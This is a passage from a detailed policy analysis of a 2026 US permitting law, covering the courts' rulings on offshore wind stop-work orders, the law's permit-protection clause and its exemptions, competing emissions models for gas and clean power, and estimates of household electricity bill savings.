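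Interior also acted against projects that already had permits. It canceled Lava Ridge, an Idaho wind farm that the Biden administration had approved, and ordered developers to stop building offshore wind farms. Construction of Empire Wind, off New York, stopped for a month in the spring of 2025. Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, was about 80% complete when it received its first stop-work order that August. In December, Interior suspended both projects again, along with three others.

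The Defense Department also froze its reviews of how wind farms might affect military readiness. These reviews can delay turbines on private land, where a developer may need few other federal approvals.

Some companies accepted money to give up their offshore wind leases. In June 2026 the administration agreed to pay the developer Invenergy $765 million for four leases, and Invenergy agreed to invest in US oil and gas, according to Law360's *US Pays Energy Co. $765M To Give Up Offshore Wind Leases*. Such deals reached nearly $2.6 billion that month, according to Engineering News-Record's *Trump Offshore Wind Energy Buyout Deals Grow to Nearly $2.6B*. By 9 November the total was nearly $4 billion, ABC News reported.

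### What the courts decided

Developers and states won most of the cases over freezes and stop-work orders. The administration did better when it asked judges for permission to reconsider an approval.

| Date | Ruling | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A judge lifted the first stop-work order on Revolution Wind | Developer |
| November 2025 | A judge let Interior reconsider its approval of SouthCoast Wind, off Massachusetts | Administration |
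| December 2025 | A judge struck down the freeze on wind approvals | States |
| January and February 2026 | Judges let all five suspended offshore projects resume | Developers |
| August 2026 | A judge halted the Defense Department's freeze | Renewable energy and environmental groups |

Some judges in the cases over the five suspended projects suggested that the government was not making its national security claim in good faith, according to Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism*. The Oregon judge based the August ruling on a finding that the Defense Department had probably missed its legal deadlines, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*.

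The SouthCoast ruling shows that the administration can also attack a project less openly, by declining to defend its approval in court. The Justice Department normally defends a wind farm's approval when opponents sue. In at least five such cases, it has instead asked the judge for a "voluntary remand", which sends the approval back to the agency to reconsider, according to Heatmap's *Did Trump Just Sign Away His War on Offshore Wind?* (2026). Judges granted the request for SouthCoast and for Atlantic Shores, a New Jersey project that has since collapsed.

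### Why Democrats made protection a condition

The five suspended projects won injunctions, but only after waiting three to six weeks. Interior could still issue another order on a different ground, and lenders had to consider that risk.

The older permitting laws did little to stop an administration from blocking wind and solar projects. Congress wrote them to prevent environmental harm, and they rely on the government trying to finish its reviews, as the Institute for Progress points out. A court can cancel a permit that an agency granted too carelessly, but these laws have no comparable penalty for an agency that stalls a project or suspends it for political reasons.

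House Republicans had also shown that they would give up this protection under pressure. The SPEED Act originally limited the administration's power to change or revoke permits, but a late amendment exempted anything agencies did between 20 January 2025 and the day the bill became law, Heatmap reported. The amendment would have shielded nearly everything the administration had done to wind farms by then.

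Whitehouse explained his position on the Senate floor after he and Heinrich suspended the talks. According to the Congressional Record on GovInfo, he had been "pretty pleased" with the negotiations, but Revolution Wind, a wind project in his home state, had already survived one stop-work order when it received a second.

In October 2026, while the bill was pending, the administration asked a court to let it redo Revolution Wind's approval. Whitehouse had warned that more moves against wind and solar could derail the bill, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo*. He continued to support the deal despite the request.

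### Which permits the Act protects

Section 1401 limits when an agency may change or revoke a federal permit for a project that the federal government does not sponsor. The agency may not do so in a way that would "interfere with or prevent the construction or operation at normal capacity", according to Arnold & Porter's memo for C2ES Action (2026) on the text that became law.

According to Sankar's *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits* (2026), the September bill protected permits in effect on or after 16 September 2026. Offshore wind farms already under construction would meet that test, but Lava Ridge probably would not, because Interior had canceled it the year before.

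That version let an agency act in cases of fraud, court orders, violations of law, or new threats that were "specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". The agency had to meet a high standard of proof, and if it failed, it would owe the developer 25% to 50% of the developer's costs (Jllo, 2026, *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent*).

The sponsors' November substitute changed some of the most important wording:

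| Point | September bill | Substitute, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Operation it protects | "Full capacity" | "Normal capacity" |
| Court orders | An agency may change a permit to comply with one | Still exempt, and Earthjustice reads the exemption as covering responses to other court decisions too |
| Later laws and regulations | No clear exemption | Exempts action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation" |

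The change to "normal capacity" gives agencies some room to limit a project's output. If a new rule required a wind farm to slow its turbines on nights when bats migrate, the farm could no longer run at full capacity, but a judge might well call its output normal.

The third change probably corrects a mistake. Lawyers had noticed that the September bill would exempt a fully permitted project from future regulations, and Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) described this exemption as clearly an oversight.

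### The offshore wind payments

Whitehouse said the bill would stop the administration from using public money to pay developers to give up wind leases and requiring them to invest in fossil fuels instead, according to ABC News. Ending these payments took a separate provision because permit protection doesn't help a project whose owner agrees to leave.

The deals combined a payment with a promise to invest in oil and gas, so his description might not cover a future deal that drops the promise. He also did not suggest that companies would have to return the nearly $4 billion or that they would get their leases back.

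### A stop-work order in 2027

Suppose an offshore wind farm has all its federal permits and has spent $3 billion on construction. On 1 March 2027 Interior orders it to stop for 90 days, citing a classified report that the turbines interfere with military radar. Each day of delay costs the developer $2 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

The order plainly interferes with construction, so Interior needs an exemption. If it claims a new threat, radar would be weak evidence, because the Defense Department considers radar before Interior approves a wind farm. Evidence that a foreign government had tampered with the turbines' control systems would be far stronger. Interior could also argue that it is acting under an "applicable regulation", since its offshore wind rules have long let it suspend a lease for national security or defense.

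The developer asks a federal court for an injunction. The judge can read the classified report in private, as judges did in early 2026. If the judge lifts the order after 30 days, the developer will have lost $60 million.

Under the September bill's formula, what the developer could recover depends on the meaning of "costs":

| Costs that count | Amount | Payment at 25% | Payment at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
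| Everything spent on the project | $3 billion | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| Only the 30-day delay | $60 million | $15 million | $30 million |

Having to pay $750 million would frighten almost any agency, but $15 million would not cover the developer's loss. Heatmap reported that lawyers also worried a company might deliberately cause a permitting delay to win a large payout in court.

Some developers will not sue. Many have several projects before the federal government and may fear that a lawsuit over one will hurt the others, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms*. A company with four applications pending at Interior might absorb the $60 million instead.

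### Does the law bind the administration?

Whitehouse and Heinrich say the law stops the administration from blocking wind and solar projects. For permits already issued, they have a good argument. Previously, a developer had to show that a stop-work order was arbitrary or broke some other rule. Now it can cite a direct prohibition, and the agency has to explain why an exemption applies. Judges will give limited weight to House Speaker Johnson's statement that the bill prevents political cancellations, but the statement makes it awkward for the administration to argue that Congress intended something else.

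House Democratic leaders object that the law guarantees nothing for low-carbon projects. This objection is strongest for projects that still need a permit. For other projects, the dispute is mainly about the exemption for action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation".

Arnold & Porter reads these words as covering the adoption and enforcement of general laws, such as a new pollution limit. Read literally, they could also cover a stop-work order against a single wind farm, because Interior can nearly always cite a law or regulation for its action. The literal reading would leave the developer with almost no protection.

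Judges will probably reject the literal reading, since courts try not to interpret one clause so broadly that it makes the rest of a section pointless. Arnold & Porter relies on a similar principle elsewhere in its memo, citing the Supreme Court in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). But the quoted words are not expressly limited to general rules, and a developer could lose months while the courts settle their meaning.

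The exemption for court decisions is a second weak point. Sankar doubted that a government could easily get a court to order it to undo its own permit, but the offshore wind cases suggest a way to get something close to that. A local group sues, the Justice Department asks for a remand, and Interior treats the judge's decision as authority to reopen the approval. Whether this would work depends on how closely Interior's new decision must follow from the court's.

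The Act's limits on NEPA lawsuits make this route harder, because they should leave the administration fewer chances to concede. But opponents of offshore wind can also sue under laws that protect whales and fisheries, and the Act restricts the courts less in those cases.

### "I will not approve wind turbines"

On 9 November, the day of the Senate's first vote, a reporter told Trump that wind was part of the bill. He answered that the bill "hasn't been fully negotiated" and added, "I will not approve wind turbines because wind turbines are a major loser," according to ABC News.

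He can partly keep that promise, because an agency that meets the Act's deadlines can still refuse an application. However, the November substitute included sections on "ensuring fairness for specific types of covered projects" and "avoiding unreasonable delays in permitting", which generally aimed to prevent a president from obstructing projects or refusing outright to permit a type of energy. An official would therefore have a weak legal case for rejecting a wind farm simply because it was a wind farm, but a much stronger one for rejecting it over eagle deaths or a shipping lane, whatever the real motive.

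Trump's remark could help a developer prove that motive. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked his first administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason was "contrived". But such rulings are rare, and judges usually accept an agency's stated reason if the record supports it. Solar developers would have less evidence, since Trump's remark was only about wind.

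At the signing on 3 December, Trump promised to build "the biggest projects anywhere in the world". Portuondo expects him and the Democrats who backed the bill to clash over which kinds of energy get investment.

Trump's agencies have shown little sign of backing down. Heatmap reported that as of 7 December, four days after the signing, the Justice Department's requests to reconsider Revolution Wind and the New England Wind projects were still pending. But some observers think a small change in the law will make it harder for Trump to fight offshore wind, and anti-wind activists are unhappy about the change.

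### The same protection for gas

Permit certainty also protects projects that a later president may want to stop. Sankar recounts that John Podesta, who advised President Biden on climate policy, warned that the bill would give Trump a "loaded Howitzer" for approving projects on public land, because courts could not reverse the approvals. Bookbinder considered permit certainty the biggest problem in the September bill because it would freeze the terms of every federal permit a project held and make those terms almost impossible to enforce.

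The enacted text is milder than that. Arnold & Porter argues that the section protects only final authorizations, and that inspections and most penalties for violating a permit would not count as interference.

The portable gas turbines that some data centers use for on-site power are a harder case. A large installation now needs an air permit before construction. In January 2026 the EPA took a step toward treating portable turbines like construction equipment, which needs no site permit, but it must first write another rule. The September bill protected even an agency's finding that a project needed no permit, so Jllo asks whether a later EPA could withdraw a letter telling a data center that its turbines were exempt.

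Under the enacted text, a later EPA could change the general rule and argue that it was acting under an "applicable regulation". Interior might use the same phrase against a wind farm. If judges read it broadly, a future administration will have more control over the turbines covered by the EPA rule, but wind farms will have less protection from the current administration.

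## Will the law bring more gas power or more clean power?

The law will probably bring more gas power and more clean power. Gas should gain first, because companies can get approval for a pipeline sooner than for a long power line. Most of the benefit to wind and solar will come in the 2030s. Four research teams have modeled the bill's effect on emissions, and nearly all their scenarios show a small cut. But none of the models covers the whole bill, and a modest amount of extra gas or leaking methane could cancel the cut.

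### Why critics expect more gas

On 13 October 2026, 185 community, labor, climate and environmental justice groups urged congressional leaders to oppose the bill, calling it a "back-door deal" for huge AI data centers and the fossil fuel plants that would power them (Center for Biological Diversity, *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers*, 2026). A month later, TIME reported that environmentalists expected the bill to make gas-powered data centers easier to build (Chow, *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’*, 2026).

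People who expect the law to bring more gas power point first to fuel supply. A gas plant at a data center needs a pipeline, and the law exempts some pipeline work from NEPA review, extends the general permits for stream crossings and makes it harder for states to refuse water certification. Terminals that liquefy gas for export also need federal approval, so they benefit from the shorter reviews and limits on lawsuits. More pipelines and terminals give drillers more places to sell gas. Data center developers are attractive customers because they have a lot of money and want power quickly.

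Once a company has built a gas plant or pipeline, it has a strong incentive to run it for 30 years or more. Permit certainty would also limit a later president's power to withdraw the approvals. Environmental groups warned that this protection favors fossil fuels, even though the transmission reforms are a clear win for clean energy (Boudreau, 2026, *Why green groups won't endorse the Senate permitting deal*). Earthjustice president Abigail Dillen argued that the bill would give Trump "more legal runway" to approve harmful projects and would stop his successors from repairing the damage (Gearino, 2026, *As Permitting Bill Debate Approaches, Senators Have Fresh Doubts and an Ultimatum*).

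The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Sierra Club also liked the transmission provisions but didn't think they justified the law's drawbacks. St. John reports that NRDC president Manish Bapna said the climate and affordability crises would get worse if the new wires carried power from fossil fuels. After the House vote, Earthjustice's Sambhav Sankar wrote in *After BAAJA, Earthjustice’s Work Really Begins* that he expected the law to accelerate a "gas rush" (Sankar, 2026). The Environmental Integrity Project, which tracks industrial pollution, made a similar prediction in *“Permitting Reform” Bill Will Boost Pollution and Data Center Development* (Environmental Integrity, 2026).

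Gas plants also pollute the air near them with nitrogen oxides, which form smog and fine particles. The Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a study that estimated the health costs of air pollution from data centers at $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion a year by 2028. In the study's high-growth scenario, the pollution could contribute to about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Those figures cover data centers in general, so the law would cause only part of the harm.

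Some of these disputes are already in court. In September, three environmental groups sued the developers of two data center campuses in San Antonio over gas plants that the groups consider illegal, according to Environmental Integrity's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). Over the summer, the EPA exempted "islanded" plants, which supply a data center without a grid connection, from rules on some pollutants that cause acid rain, Liu and colleagues report. The exemption is not part of the Act, but it adds to critics' suspicion that the federal government is making on-site gas plants easier to build.

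### Why supporters expect mostly clean power

Supporters of the law argue that if it lets more projects of every kind connect to the grid, most of them should be clean. At the end of 2025, developers were waiting to connect more than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage, and renewables and storage made up 85% of that total, according to King and colleagues.

Wind and solar also depend more on new transmission. A company can build a gas plant beside its customer and pipe in the fuel, but it has to put a wind farm where the wind blows. King and colleagues found that full environmental impact statements took a median of about 34 months for 53 transmission lines and 15 months for 35 pipelines, so a law that shortens both reviews could save more time on transmission lines.

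Several climate and clean energy groups found this persuasive:

- **The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES)**, a research group whose advocacy arm backed the bill. Its president, Nathaniel Keohane, told St. John that easier connections and more lines "will let clean energy win out".
- **Evergreen Action**, one of the climate groups that considered power lines and solar farms essential for fighting global warming, as Plumer and Diaz (2026), in *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines*, report.
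- **Advanced Energy United**, a trade group that backed the bill, as did the American Clean Power Association. Its president, Heather O'Neill, blamed slow and outdated rules for keeping clean power off the grid, ABC News reports.

Senator Whitehouse wants to build the grid now so that it is ready when Congress starts charging companies for their carbon pollution. In *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act* (Whitehouse, 2026), he accepts that "a few pipelines may advance" but expects a large increase in clean energy. He predicts 25% more solar capacity, 28% more wind, 69% more battery storage and 16% less natural gas, but does not name the source of these figures. He also says that solar, wind and batteries make up roughly 90% of new additions to the grid.

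The connection queue makes the clean energy case look somewhat stronger than it is, because developers build only a small share of the projects in the queue. Islanded gas plants never join a queue, so the 85% figure leaves out the plants that worry critics most.

### How much gas do developers plan for data centers?

Estimates of generating capacity for data centers range from about 90 to 189 gigawatts. The Center for Biological Diversity puts gas generation to serve data centers at 189 gigawatts, up from roughly 4 gigawatts in early 2024. Volcovici (2026), in *Gas plants for US data centers to be major source*, reports that the Environmental Integrity Project counted 74 gas projects with 143 gigawatts of capacity that would supply data centers directly. Evergreen Action's figure of about 90 gigawatts covers all power plants proposed at data center sites.

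Developers will not build all of it, since the highest estimate nearly matches BloombergNEF's forecast for all data center demand in 2035.

The emissions estimates differ even more. The Environmental Integrity Project expects its 74 projects to emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as Australia or France. In Texas alone, 32 proposed plants could emit 287 million tons (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Proposed Texas AI power plants could emit 287 million tons*). But Liu and colleagues report that BloombergNEF estimates all the gas plants planned for data center sites would raise US power emissions by about 10% from their 2025 level. US power plants emit roughly 1.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, so that would be about 150 million tons.

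The 662 million figure looks like a maximum. If all 143 gigawatts ran at full power all year, they would generate about 1,250 million megawatt-hours, so the estimate implies at least 0.53 tons per megawatt-hour. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4. The group may have used the highest emissions that permits would allow, which helps in judging what regulators have agreed to but not in predicting what the plants will emit. Still, even the BloombergNEF figure is larger than the emissions cut projected for the Act in most models.

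### Do permits hold gas back?

Most gas plants at data centers are on private land and need few federal permits, but their developers have to find turbines, fuel and money.

Gas turbines have been scarce since the data center boom began. In 2025 some buyers reported waits of up to seven years for large ones. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, expected to end that year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. That is about four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. Developers can get small turbines and engines sooner, but these usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

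New gas plants have also become more expensive. NextEra Energy, which builds both gas and renewable plants, said in 2025 that they cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, roughly three times as much as in 2022. At that price, the 143 gigawatts in the Environmental Integrity Project's count would cost about $343 billion. The largest technology companies can raise that kind of money, but many smaller developers cannot.

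The Act can do nothing about either problem, but it can help with pipelines, especially in places such as New York and New England, where existing pipelines run close to full in winter and states have blocked new ones. In Texas, a pipeline that stays within the state normally needs no FERC certificate, so a data center there with its own gas plant may get almost no benefit from the Act.

This weakens the critics' case about the next few years, when turbine supply will probably limit gas power more than permits do. It weakens their case about the 2030s less, because turbine manufacturers are expanding their factories and a pipeline that opens in 2031 could supply plants that nobody has proposed yet.

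### Gas exports

King and colleagues expect US exports of liquefied natural gas to rise by 76% to 145% by 2040 without the Act. The September bill would raise them by a further 8% to 15%.

US emissions totals include the methane that leaks from American wells and pipelines and the fuel that terminals burn to chill gas for export, but not the carbon dioxide released when a power plant in Japan or Germany burns that gas. Whether gas exports help or harm the climate depends on whether the foreign buyer would otherwise have used coal or wind. Exports also raise gas prices at home, which makes American gas plants less competitive with renewables.

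The two sides had much the same argument over the 2024 permitting bill from Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso, which never became law. The Hill reported that they agreed the bill's transmission provisions would help the climate but disagreed about how much its fossil fuel provisions would add to emissions. John Larsen of Rhodium Group said a new administration might be able to use executive action to do much of what the fossil fuel provisions required. That largely happened in 2025, when the Interior Department's emergency procedures sped up oil and gas reviews without a new law. The 2026 Act may therefore add little to gas development while Trump is in office and more afterward.

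### How many power lines will open, and when?

The climate case for the law depends heavily on whether it brings more gas power or more clean power. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, a study of the September bill, projects 30% more transmission capacity by 2041 than without the bill, and more than twice as much capacity between regions. According to Gearino, the study's central scenario also includes 60 gigawatts of extra clean power and a small increase in gas plants that fades over time.

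Some of the modeled dates look early. The low-emissions case in NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) allows new lines between regions starting in 2032. But FERC still has to write its rules, and most lines planned under those rules would open between 2035 and 2040.

Resources for the Future also projects near-term cuts of roughly 200 million tons a year in power sector emissions, before new long-distance transmission lines could make much difference. Most of these early cuts would probably come from letting more wind and solar projects go ahead, which requires cooperation from an administration that has spent two years obstructing them. Developers have also lost money, because in 2025 Congress ended the main tax credits for most new wind and solar projects.

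NRDC objects that other models credit the bill with all the benefits of FERC's Order 1920, which already requires long-term planning inside each region. When NRDC separated the two, it found that the bill would cut power sector emissions by 54 million tons in 2038 and the order would cut them by another 39 million. By 2050, the order would account for 74 million tons and the bill for only 33 million. NRDC's method is fair if the order survives in court. If judges overturn it, the bill would keep similar planning requirements in place, and much of the order's benefit should be credited to the bill.

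### Will data centers burn gas on site anyway?

Many developers will go ahead with their gas plans. They made those plans before Congress passed the Act, and few can wait until the late 2030s for a new power line.

Rob Gramlich, the president of Grid Strategies, accepted that building gas plants on site is a quick way to power a data center. But he said the bill would "open up a lot more options" and that many states, utilities and technology companies want cleaner power (Kaufman, Hirji and Millan, 2026, *How the Senate Permitting Deal Could Reduce US Carbon Emissions*). He may well be right about data centers that open in the late 2030s.

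The future of the gas plants that developers build in the meantime is less clear. If a data center opens in 2029 with a 1,000-megawatt gas plant that runs at 80% of capacity and emits 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, the plant would emit 2.8 million tons a year.

| What the owner does | Years of regular use | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to clean grid power when a new line opens in 2036 | 7 | 20 million tons |
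| Keeps running the plant for its full life | 30 | 84 million tons |

The owner has already paid for the plant, so it will compare the cost of fuel with the price of grid power. An efficient plant uses about 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour. NRDC's main forecast puts gas at $4.64 per MMBtu in 2050, which makes the fuel cost about $32 per megawatt-hour. Its low-price forecast is $2.75 per MMBtu, or about $19 per megawatt-hour. Switching to the grid would save the owner money only if grid power, including transmission charges, cost less than the fuel. So the critics are right to worry that a temporary gas plant will become permanent. A company could still switch to meet its own climate targets or because a state required it.

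The Act's data center charge also slightly favors gas, because a data center with no grid connection avoids it. In the earlier example of a 300-megawatt data center, charging for both the upgrades and a share of the old grid adds about $6 per megawatt-hour if the data center runs at 80% of capacity. That could decide a close case, but most developers care far more about opening a year earlier.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that anyone building a new data center has "got to develop power to supply it", ABC News reports. That is a stronger rule than Congress wrote, because the transmission charge does not require companies to develop power. If officials press them to do it anyway, many will choose gas because they can build gas plants beside the data center.

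### What the emissions models found

NRDC collected the results of all four models, including its own. For scale, 100 million tons is about 2% of US greenhouse gas emissions in 2025.

| Model | What it covers | Change in yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|
| C2ES and Greenline Insights | Power sector | 173 million tons lower in 2035 |
| Resources for the Future | Power sector | 50 to 175 million tons lower in 2040 |
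| King and colleagues | Whole economy | 5 to 148 million tons lower in 2040 |
| NRDC, low-emissions case | Power sector | 54 million tons lower in 2038 |
| NRDC, high-emissions case | Power sector | 30 million tons higher in 2038 |

Each team uses a computer model to project which plants and lines would be built with and without parts of the bill, then compares the results. Resources for the Future used a model that divides the country into 90 regions. Its central estimate is that power sector emissions in 2040 would be about 110 million tons lower with the bill than without it. Emissions still grow over time in its scenarios, but more slowly with the bill.

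The range in King and colleagues' results comes mostly from their assumptions about the wider economy. The bill adds 249 gigawatts of clean power by 2040 if gas is expensive and renewables are cheap, but only 17 gigawatts if gas is cheap, renewables are expensive and the economy grows strongly. Heatmap's *New Modeling Finds Permitting Bill Would Likely Cut Emissions* (2026) reports that King told reporters readers should treat the results as a guide to the direction of the effect, not a precise count.

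Oil Change International, which opposes the bill, points out in *BAAJA Proponents’ Own Modeling Illuminates Bill’s Failures* (2026) that the bill would cut total emissions from 2027 to 2040 by at most 2.4% in the same study, and that the study leaves out permit certainty. Both criticisms are fair. The group also says that US emissions rise between 2033 and 2040 in the high-emissions scenario. It seems to be comparing later years with earlier ones, because King and colleagues find lower emissions with the bill than without it in every scenario. Emissions can rise for other reasons while the bill slows the increase.

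NRDC's high-emissions case is the only modeled result in which emissions go up. It assumes cheaper gas, more data centers and continued obstruction of wind and solar until 2028, but NRDC compares it with a baseline that has more expensive gas and fewer data centers. NRDC did not run the same pessimistic assumptions without the bill, so some, perhaps most, of the increase would have happened anyway. NRDC acknowledges that the bill may not be fully responsible for these conditions and presents the case as an outer limit.

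### How much extra gas would cancel the cut?

A more serious weakness is that most of the models assume the same electricity demand with and without the bill. Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, considers this implausible. In *Why I don't believe BAAJA would reduce emissions* (Kircher, 2026), he argues that easier connections and cheaper power would bring more data centers, bitcoin mines and aluminum smelters. Unless clean plants met all of that extra demand, gas plants would supply the rest and emissions would rise.

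Kircher illustrates this with a hypothetical law that raises electricity demand by 2.5% and clean generation by 5%. Because clean sources supply less than half of US power, their extra output would cover only 90% of the new demand. Gas would supply the other 10%, so emissions would rise slightly. The logic is sound, but the percentages are only illustrative. Wind and solar generate nearly a fifth of US power, and if Whitehouse's predicted increases are right, their extra output would equal about 5% of all generation. That would be twice the new demand in Kircher's example, so emissions would fall.

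Kircher's other objection may matter more. He estimates that the bill would add about 100 million tons of emissions a year outside the power sector, from methane leaks and from factories and regions that start using more gas. This is one opponent's rough estimate, and King and colleagues, whose model includes pipelines and the whole economy, still find a small net cut in emissions. But Kircher measured methane's warming over the standard 100 years, which gives it far less weight than a 20-year measure, so his choice of period did not exaggerate the methane.

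A simple calculation shows how much depends on his estimate. It starts with the cut of 110 million tons that Resources for the Future projects for 2040, and assumes that gas plants emitting 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour supply all the extra demand.

| Added emissions outside the power sector | Cut that remains | Extra gas-fired demand that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 million tons | 31 gigawatts, running constantly |
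| 100 million tons (Kircher) | 10 million tons | 3 gigawatts, running constantly |

Without the added emissions, the cut would become an increase only if the law created demand equal to about two-fifths of what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects all US data centers to use in 2030. That is very unlikely, since most of those data centers will open with or without the law. But if Kircher's estimate is right, three extra one-gigawatt campuses would be enough.

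A small cut therefore seems somewhat more likely than an increase. Kevin Rennert, who helped write the Resources for the Future study, told Gearino that he knew of no estimate for the bill as a whole. He advised people to look at several analyses before making up their minds.

Climate groups also disagree about strategy, so better models would not settle the whole dispute. *The bipartisan energy bill tearing the climate movement apart* (Bittle and Corona, 2026) describes one camp that concentrates on blocking fossil fuels and another that concentrates on building clean energy. The first camp sees a new pipeline as a loss that lasts for decades, and the right to challenge it in court as one of the few tools that have worked. The second argues that a country that cannot build power lines cannot stop burning gas, however many pipelines it blocks. Whitehouse is betting that a later Congress will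 pass stronger climate policy, and that the new grid will then be worth far more than the models show. If that doesn't happen, the lines will still carry whatever power is cheapest, which in some regions will be gas.

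## Will the law lower electricity bills?

The law will probably make household electricity bills slightly lower than they would be without it, mostly in the 2030s. The most detailed study puts the saving at $41 to $66 a year in 2035, while the White House promises up to $366. Bills could still rise in the meantime, because the law does little about several of the costs that have pushed them up.

### What supporters promise

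Whitehouse expects the law to cut Americans' electricity costs by more than $10 billion a year. He cites no study for that figure and doesn't say when the savings would start. If all $10 billion went to the country's roughly 140 million residential customers, each would save about $71 a year. But households use less than 40% of US electricity, so if businesses shared the savings in proportion to their use, the average household would save less than $30 a year.

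Whitehouse counts a further $35 billion in savings over ten years from the data center charge, which matches the Grid Strategies estimate. Adding this to the $10 billion could count the same money twice, because some models of the bill already include the charge in their total savings.

The jobs figure could mean 100,000 people at work in a typical year, or 100,000 job-years. A job-year is one person's work for one year, so a crew of 500 that spends four years on a power line counts as 2,000 job-years. If Whitehouse means job-years over a decade, about 10,000 people would be at work at a time. Some of them would have left other construction jobs.

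The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated on 28 October that household electric bills would eventually fall by $178 to $251 a year if environmental impact statements took two years on average, according to EconoTimes' *CEA Projects Long-Run U.S. Output Gains of Up to $164 Billion* (2026). Trapnell's *Americans Could Save $250 on Energy Bills After BAAJA Bill, Senator Says* (2026) reports that Senator Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, promised savings of about $250. He was probably using the top of the council's range.

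By the signing, the promised savings had grown to $366 a year, along with up to $243 billion a year in extra economic output, according to EconoTimes' *Trump signs law to change US energy project permitting* (2026). The $243 billion is the high estimate from a faster scenario in the council's report, and the $366 probably comes from the same scenario. That scenario assumes agencies finish impact statements in one year on average, half the time Congress allowed for most of them in 2023.

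Families would also wait a long time for these savings. EconoTimes reports that the council's model shows almost no extra output in the first three years and takes about 18 years, until late 2044, to reach nine-tenths of the gain. The council also measured progress from 2022, when impact statements took an average of 4.2 years, so it counted some improvement that agencies had already made by 2024, before the Act passed. On the other hand, it left out shorter reviews and any savings from fewer lawsuits.

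*The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026) gives a reason to distrust any precise figure of this kind. Bagley, a law professor, finds strong evidence that federal permitting substantially hinders construction, but he concludes that available studies can't reliably measure the burden, partly because they miss projects that developers redesigned to avoid a review or never proposed at all.

### Where the $1.5 trillion comes from

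Administration officials say the law could unlock $1.5 trillion in investment, according to the Associated Press' *Trump will sign a bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). The number probably comes from the consultancy McKinsey. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, had already used it in *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster*, alongside other figures that match McKinsey's.

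McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting* estimates that projects worth $240 billion to $280 billion enter federal permitting each year, and that permitting takes four to five years on average, weighted by project value. Multiplying the two gives the total value of projects in permitting at any one time, which McKinsey puts at $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The total covers eight sectors, including mines, factories and transport as well as energy.

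Most of this is not new investment. If $280 billion of projects enter review each year and reviews take five years, $1.4 trillion of projects is waiting at any time. If reviews took two and a half years instead, $700 billion would be waiting. The other $700 billion of construction would start earlier, but that increase would happen only once. After that, companies would go back to starting $280 billion of projects a year, unless faster permits led them to propose more. McKinsey also estimates that cutting permitting time by one year would be worth at least $22 billion in returns to investors.

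### What the energy models found

The best independent evidence on bills comes from energy models, because the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates normally cover federal spending and revenue. In *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*, Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026) compared the power system in the 48 contiguous states with and without the bill's main provisions. They expect the provisions to make residential prices 3% to 4% lower in 2035, but bills only 2% to 3% lower, because people use a little more electricity when it is cheaper. They expect households to save $36 billion to $56 billion in total through 2035.

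According to Trapnell's *How BAAJA could wipe hundreds of dollars from household energy bills* (2026), the center-left think tank Third Way commissioned the study from researchers at Rhodium Group. The 2040 figure in this table comes from King and colleagues' earlier study of the September bill, Rhodium Group's *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts*.

| Estimate | Yearly saving per household | When |
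|---|---|---|
| White House, at the signing | Up to $366 | Long run, probably with one-year reviews |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $178 to $251 | Long run, with two-year reviews |
| Whitehouse, if households got all of it | About $71 | No date given |
| Rhodium Group | $50 to $78 | 2040 |
| Kolus and colleagues | $41 to $66 | 2035 |

The transmission provisions alone would save $13 to $48 in 2035. The rest of the savings comes from cheaper gas pipelines, permit certainty for wind farms and the data center charge. In Colorado, for example, permit certainty lets about a gigawatt of wind power open within a year, and the average household saves $33 to $87 in 2035.

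Some of these assumptions look generous. In New York, Kolus and colleagues credit permit certainty with 1.7 gigawatts of offshore wind in 2027, but judges had let the suspended offshore projects resume before the Act passed. They also assume that data centers in New York pay for new generating capacity, which the Act's charge leaves out. Their estimate is still the best available, and they call it conservative because they left out other parts of the legislation that they think would lower electricity bills further.

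Even the top of the 2035 range is small compared with recent increases in bills. The average residential bill rose by $264 a year between 2021 and 2024, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. The administration's other energy policies may cost households more than the law saves them. NRDC's *How Trump’s Actions Are Hiking Utility Bills and Destroying Investments* (2026) puts the average increase from those policies at $230 a year. NRDC is a committed opponent of the policies, but even a third of its figure would exceed the law's savings in 2035.

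### What makes up a household bill

A home that uses 10.5 megawatt-hours a year at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour pays about $1,785. The split below roughly follows national averages that the Energy Information Administration has published in recent years, but the actual split varies a lot between utilities.

| Part of the bill | Rough amount | What the Act could change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
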